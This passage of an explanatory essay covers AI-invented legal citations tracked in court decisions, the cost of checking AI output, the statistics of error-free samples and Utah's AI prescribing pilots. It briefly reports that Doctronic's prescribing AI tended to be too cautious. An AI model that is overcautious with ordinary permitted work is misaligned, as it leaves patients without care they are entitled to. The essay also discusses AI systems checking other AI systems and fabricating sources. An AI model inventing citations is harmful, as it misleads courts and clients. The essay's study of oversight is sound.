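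The details of this case, *Mata v. Avianca*, are in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in April 2025. It mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from an AI, so it leaves out mere accusations and false material that nobody noticed. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Stanford CIS) gives an early count of 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. By November 23, 2026, the count was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

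Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves. They may not know where to look up a decision, so checking is harder for them than for a lawyer. In the UK, a separate count by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 in October, but it includes both suspected and confirmed cases.

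The number of new cases in Charlotin's database seems to be falling: 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Delays in finding cases may explain some of this decline. Based on the November figures, about 1,630 cases date from before May 17, but the database contained only 1,455 on that day, so roughly 175 were still missing. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too, and another 60 third-quarter cases would erase the drop from the second quarter.

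Even if the decline is real, lawyers may not be checking more. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. The number of false citations recorded in court depends on how many the AI invents, how many the user catches, and how many a judge notices and writes about. Nobody has measured these separately, so we can't tell from the count whether checking has changed.

Charlotin doesn't consider false citations a major problem, and the total is small compared with the number of lawsuits. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 known cases in the United States with the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed there since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. But many of those lawsuits presumably involved no AI. If only one in 100 included a document drafted with AI, the rate would be about one in 420, and that still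 counts only the errors that someone caught.

### Real cases, false claims

According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. These are harder to spot than a citation to a decision that doesn't exist.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that a brief contained false quotations from real cases. The lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of what the courts had decided. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. On November 13, 2026, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

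The cost rule helps explain why such errors go uncaught. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and a false citation leads to a $5,000 fine. Looking up whether a decision exists takes perhaps two minutes, or $10, so it is worthwhile if more than one citation in 500 is invented. Reading the decision to see whether it supports the argument might take half an hour, or $150, and would be worthwhile only if more than one in 33 were wrong. The loss can be much larger than a fine, since the client may lose the case and the lawyer's reputation may suffer.

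Some legal research tools have made errors often enough that even the slower check would have been worth the time. These tools search a database of real decisions before they answer, but Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that leading ones still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Newer tools may do better.

Consultants have made similar mistakes. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte Australia would refund part of the A$440,000 it had charged the government for a report on automatic welfare penalties. The report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to research that didn't exist. A revised version disclosed that Deloitte had used generative AI. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found the errors after noticing a book attributed to a colleague.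 He knew the field well enough to doubt that the book existed, just as the students knew enough to doubt that the grandmother in the word problem was 114.

### New rules for checking

Courts have begun to require the easiest of these checks. UNC Law Library describes a new court rule that requires people who file documents to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The legal database Lexis now attaches notices to court decisions that contain citations it can't verify. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers free tools that compare citations with real court records, so people without a lawyer can use them. Such tools can confirm that a decision exists much more easily than they can judge whether it supports an argument.

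In December 2025, a federal court in Mississippi disqualified lawyers who had misused Grok, an AI chatbot, and ordered an audit of all their past filings, according to Charlotin. The court had found five other cases in which the same lawyers or their firm admitted misusing AI. It treated the known errors as a reason to check the rest of the filings, as a sampling inspector does after finding too many bad cards.

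Being caught doesn't always make people check. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a lawyer in Alabama who promised not to cite invented cases again, then cited more at the end of the next sentence. The students who learned from feedback had seen the right answer after every conversation, but a lawyer hears only about the false citations that someone else notices, and may file many others without consequence.

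STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 that require each submission to include a video of an author explaining the work. The program committee's reason, given in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors can still use AI, but at least one of them has to learn the argument well enough to present it, and may find a mistake while doing so. Reviewers still have to check the mathematics, because an author can clearly explain a wrong proof.

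## Whether trust in AI should follow the same path

Someone who has stopped checking what an AI produces can defend the habit with an argument from the history of computers:

1. People were right to drop checks on computers as measured error rates fell.
2. AI's error rates are falling too.
3. So people should drop checks on AI in the same way.

### The case for checking less

Compilers, which Haldar compares with AI coding tools, are the most encouraging precedent for trusting AI. Many FORTRAN users relied on test runs instead of reading the compiled code, even while the compiler still had bugs.

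There is also evidence that AI makes fewer mistakes than it used to. Anthropic's staff stepped in less often as Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Charlotin attributes most of the apparent fall in false citations to better models and tools.

The human checks people would give up can also be weak, and under the cost rule, a check that catches few problems has little value. In Anthropic's experiment, an AI program blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers refused. Doctronic, a company that uses AI to refill prescriptions in Utah, says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The proposal is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

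Waiting for a better machine can also do harm. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, which people resist even though the cars are safer than human drivers. If doctors made a mistake in 2% of some routine cases and an AI in 1%, not using the AI would lead to 1,000 extra mistakes per 100,000 cases.

Finally, people may have to trust AI without checking all of its work. *The Amnesia Cycle and Why AI Is Turning Developers Back Into Testers*, an essay by a former software test manager, predicts that one engineer will direct hundreds or thousands of coding agents. No engineer could read everything those agents wrote.

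### How far AI resembles a compiler

The same essay points out that an AI agent, unlike a compiler, may write two different programs when given the same request twice. The programs may contain different mistakes, so an engineer who reads one learns little about the other.

Developers could remove this variation by fixing the model's random choices, but a more important difference would remain. A compiler only has to preserve the definite meaning of a FORTRAN statement, while an AI also has to work out what the person meant. The shop owner who wanted a discount for customers over 65 could get the same wrong program every time if the AI misunderstood the request.

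FORTRAN's users could also still check the statements they wrote. The programmer whose 47 statements became 1,000 instructions found the mistake by reading the statements. Someone who asks an agent for a program and reads none of the code can check only their request, which may be correct even when the program is wrong.

*The Amnesia Cycle* expects engineers to write down properties that a program must have however the AI writes it. For example, an engineer might require that a transfer between two accounts never changes their combined balance. A computer can test this thousands of times, and the same test still applies if the AI rewrites the whole program. But the tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of.

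The comparison with compilers is strongest when a request is exact and a machine can check the result, as when an AI proved that compressing a file with its version of zlib and then decompressing it returns the original. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to automate. Some hard tasks are easy to verify. Finding the factors of a huge number is very hard, for instance, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to check the answer.

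The article contrasts this with an AI-generated biography of the programmer Tim Bray. Bray found some big errors and many subtle ones that nobody else would have noticed, and some of the cited sources didn't support the biography. A reader who wanted to check it properly would have had to ask Bray.

### What a clean record proves

A falling error rate is a reason to drop a check only if somebody has measured the errors the check used to catch. AECL left the Therac-20's interlocks out of the Therac-25 without knowing how often they had prevented an overdose. Users of AI can avoid that mistake by checking a random sample of its output, but they also need to know how much they can conclude from a good result.

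Suppose a clinic checks 500 AI prescriptions at random and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n prescriptions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find a 95% upper limit for p by asking which error rate would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 500 prescriptions, the limit is 3/500, or 0.6%. If the true rate were higher than that, the clinic would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

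| Cases checked without finding an error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors per 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

Laplace's rule, which Baudin used for factory deliveries, gives the next prescription a 1 in 502 chance (about 0.2%) of being wrong. This figure averages over all the error rates that might be true, whereas 0.6% is a cautious upper limit.

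Whether a 0.6% error rate is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake could do. That rate may be fine for an acne cream. But Doctronic's agreement lists apixaban, a blood thinner, and six mistakes per 1,000 refills could be far too many for that drug.

The 3/n rule also holds only if the checker catches every mistake. If the clinic's doctors notice only half of them, the error rate after 500 apparently clean cases could still be as high as 1.2%. The share they notice may also shrink as the AI improves, because of the rare-target effect.

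Some systems need an error rate too low to establish by testing in any practical amount of time. In 1993 Butler and Finelli considered life-critical systems, such as flight controls, that must fail no more than once in a billion hours. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets this standard, a single computer would have to run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. Even 10,000 computers running side by side would need 34 years. Engineers therefore need other evidence, such as an analysis of the design. The same problem would apply to an AI that controlled an aircraft, however good its record.

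### When the next case is different

A clean record applies only to one system doing one mix of work, and either the system or the work can change. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals.

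AI companies also replace their models often. If a clinic checks 50 cases a month and finds no errors, after three months it can say only that the error rate is probably below 2%. If the company then replaces the model, the clinic has a record for a system it no longer uses. The new model may well be better on average but worse at something the clinic needs.

The clinic can save the cases it has checked and run each new model on them. This takes little effort and would reveal many new errors, but not errors on kinds of cases the clinic has never seen.

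An AI can also have a low average error rate but often get unusual cases wrong. Suppose 99% of refill requests are routine and the AI gets one in 10,000 of them wrong, while the other 1% are unusual and it gets one in 20 of them wrong. The overall error rate is only about 0.06%, and a random sample of 500 requests has a 74% chance of containing no errors. Unusual requests account for more than 80% of all mistakes, but the sample would include only about five such requests.

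Utah's revised agreement with Doctronic addresses this problem. Under the original terms, the AI could send refills without a doctor's prior approval after doctors had reviewed 250. The list had nearly 200 medications, so doctors would have reviewed an average of little more than one refill per medication. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now review 250 refills for each group of medications. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

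An average is also less reassuring when errors are correlated. Mistakes made by 1,000 doctors are mostly different, but if 1,000 clinics use the same model, one mistake can affect all of them on the same day. The developer may be able to correct it for all of them at once. Switching to another company's model may not avoid the problem, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

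### More harm from each error

As AI improves, people give it more power to act, so each error can cause a larger loss. The argument for checking AI less as its error rate falls leaves out this increase. If a chatbot suggests deleting the wrong folder, the user can ignore the suggestion, but an agent may delete the folder before anyone sees the mistake. If the error rate falls tenfold and the average loss per error rises a hundredfold, the expected loss per task becomes ten times as high.

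The number of tasks grows as well. Someone who asked an AI ten questions a day might now have agents taking 10,000 actions a day. Even if the error rate fell from one in 100 questions to one in 10,000 actions, errors would go from one every ten days to one every day.

People can respond by limiting what an AI can do. Anthropic's study of customers' agents found that fewer than 1% of actions appeared irreversible, so people would have far fewer requests to read if only those actions required approval. Limits on spending or access also reduce L without anyone having to find the error.

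Computers can also do more of the checking. A second AI can read every action, which no person could. Even if its errors are correlated with the first AI's and it misses half of the first AI's mistakes, it still catches the other half. But its approval should not be treated as an independent reviewer's.

Doctronic's agreement includes checks of both kinds. An AI judge reviews every conversation with a patient, but it sees only what the patient and the first AI wrote. The system also looks up the patient's latest prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. If the patient sends a photo of an old bottle and a doctor has since halved the dose, the AI judge could easily miss the error, but the Surescripts record should reveal it. This lookup works like a reconciliation, because the record comes from neither the patient nor the AI.

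### Rules that loosen and tighten

Inspectors of military supplies had formal rules for checking less after good results and more after bad ones. The 1963 version of the US sampling standard, MIL-STD-105D, had three levels of inspection. For example, a buyer might receive lots of 2,000 items and be willing to accept an average of 1% defective. Under normal inspection, the inspector checks 125 items from each lot and accepts the lot if no more than three are defective.

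If the inspector rejects two of five consecutive lots, inspection becomes *tightened*, and the inspector accepts a lot only if it has no more than two defective items in 125. Normal inspection resumes after five accepted lots in a row. If ten consecutive lots remain under tightened inspection, the inspector stops accepting the supplier's goods under the standard until the supplier acts to improve quality.

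Ten good lots in a row can earn *reduced* inspection, which here means taking only 50 items, as long as production stays regular.

These rules respond quickly to a real change. If the supplier's defect rate rises from 1% to 3%, normal inspection rejects about half of lots instead of about 4%, so tightened inspection would probably begin within a few lots. Trust also takes longer to gain than to lose, since a single rejected lot ends reduced inspection.

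An office could apply similar rules to an AI. A new model would count as a break in production, so the office would go back to normal inspection even if the old model had a perfect record.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can write initial prescriptions for acne. Nolla says it is the first such program a US state has authorized. The patient answers questions and scans their face from five angles, and the AI chooses from a list of creams and other topical treatments. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and it must turn away minors and anyone who is pregnant.

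ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages in the pilot. Two doctors must separately approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews them all afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a doctor reviews a random 10% each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a stricter schedule for the later stages, with daily reviews and then weekly samples, but the state's own description is closer to ABC News'.

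To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the pilot can't reach sampling before the end of December 2026.

Utah has similar pilots for refills. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medications, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its targets.

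| Company | What the AI prescribes | Doctors approve in advance | Doctors review every case afterwards | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health | New acne treatments | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | At least 95% |
| Legion Health | Psychiatric refills | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Doctronic | Refills for many conditions | 250 refills in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | Set by the state |

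Nolla's target is the lowest, although starting a treatment involves more judgment than renewing one. The low target may be reasonable, because two good doctors might often choose different acne creams, and the wrong cream usually does little harm. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations before the pilot, which leaves little margin above the target.

The early stages can't prove much about rare harm. If doctors disagree with the AI about five of the first 100 patients, the AI meets the target, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. Even if 500 patients had no serious adverse events, the true rate of such events could be as high as 0.6%.

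Sampling will show whether ordinary mistakes become more common, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 2,000. A 10% sample would find one about every 20 months, so it matters that doctors also review every reported side effect.

An AI and a doctor can agree and both be wrong, because the doctor reviewing a case sees the same photos and answers as the AI. If a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy, two doctors and the AI can all agree on a treatment she shouldn't have.

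A State of Utah presentation on early data from Doctronic reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the AI tended to be too cautious. After about three months, no serious safety incidents had been reported, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a clinician still had to authorize every refill at that point, so this was the safety record of the AI and the clinician together. The Therac-20's record had the same limitation, because its interlocks prevented the overdoses.

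The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. It complained that the state had not consulted it. It also warned that patients who keep renewing a prescription without an assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Neither an agreement rate nor a complaint line would reliably reveal that problem, because each refill could look correct and the patient might never know that a better drug existed. However, Utah limits how many refills a patient can get before seeing a clinician. The board has since set up a group that meets regularly with the state's AI office.

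Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that in pilots of this kind human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Sampling always has this effect. Sampling seems acceptable for acne creams, where reviewers can measure the common errors from a sample and few errors are dangerous, but it would be much harder to defend for drugs where a single mistake could kill.

Like the military standard, Utah's rules can bring checks back. After a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, stop autonomous prescribing and go back to having a doctor review everything. A gradual rise in disagreements doesn't trigger these steps, though the state can end a pilot at any time.

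Utah has also tried to make companies pay for their errors. Patients keep the right to sue, and companies must either carry insurance for harm caused by the AI or set aside their own money to cover it. Subpostmasters paid for Horizon's errors, so the Post Office had less reason to investigate the system.

### What if checking becomes the expensive part?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that checking will become the main limit on what AI can contribute to the economy. The cost of having an AI do a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because checking depends on human time and experience.

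Suppose a consultant charging $100 an hour takes 20 hours to write a report, and a colleague at the same rate takes four hours to check it. The check costs $400, or 17% of the total. If an AI can write the report for $5, the same check is 99% of the total, and a company could save nearly all of the cost by skipping it.

Catalini and colleagues worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A company may profit from leaving such work unchecked if customers or the public bear most of the losses. They also warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence.

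Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of people who can check AI's work. Accountants and programmers learn to recognize mistakes partly by doing routine work when they are young, and AI is taking over that work. They cite research that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is evidence that fewer young people are getting the experience, but it doesn't show how well the next generation will be able to check.

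The paper presents a theoretical model and doesn't measure how fast the cost of checking is falling. That cost has sometimes fallen sharply. Programmed checks replaced most of the second typists in IBM's example, and Lean can check a proof that would take a person decades to read. The model better fits tasks like checking the biography of Tim Bray, where the knowledge needed is in somebody's head. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in tools that make an AI's behavior easier to inspect, and making companies liable for the harm AI causes.

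Catalini and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI would transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to be transformative, but they think how quickly it affects society will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. If they are right, many organizations will take longer than 24 months to hand over their work to AI, which gives them more time to develop checks.

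Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The same month they described this result, Alpöge released a computer-checkable form of the Riemann hypothesis proof he had found with Claude.

Each view fits some of what has happened so far. In programming, Anthropic could change Claude Code's default from human approval to an AI check without asking a regulator, whereas in medicine the state decides when Nolla may move from one stage to the next.

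Kapoor and colleagues don't want institutions to preserve every existing check. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They say people should therefore ask how trials could become faster and more efficient. Utah's pilots are meant to produce evidence for such decisions. The state can extend Nolla's one-year agreement twice, by up to a year each time, so the pilot must end by October 2029 unless Utah changes its law.
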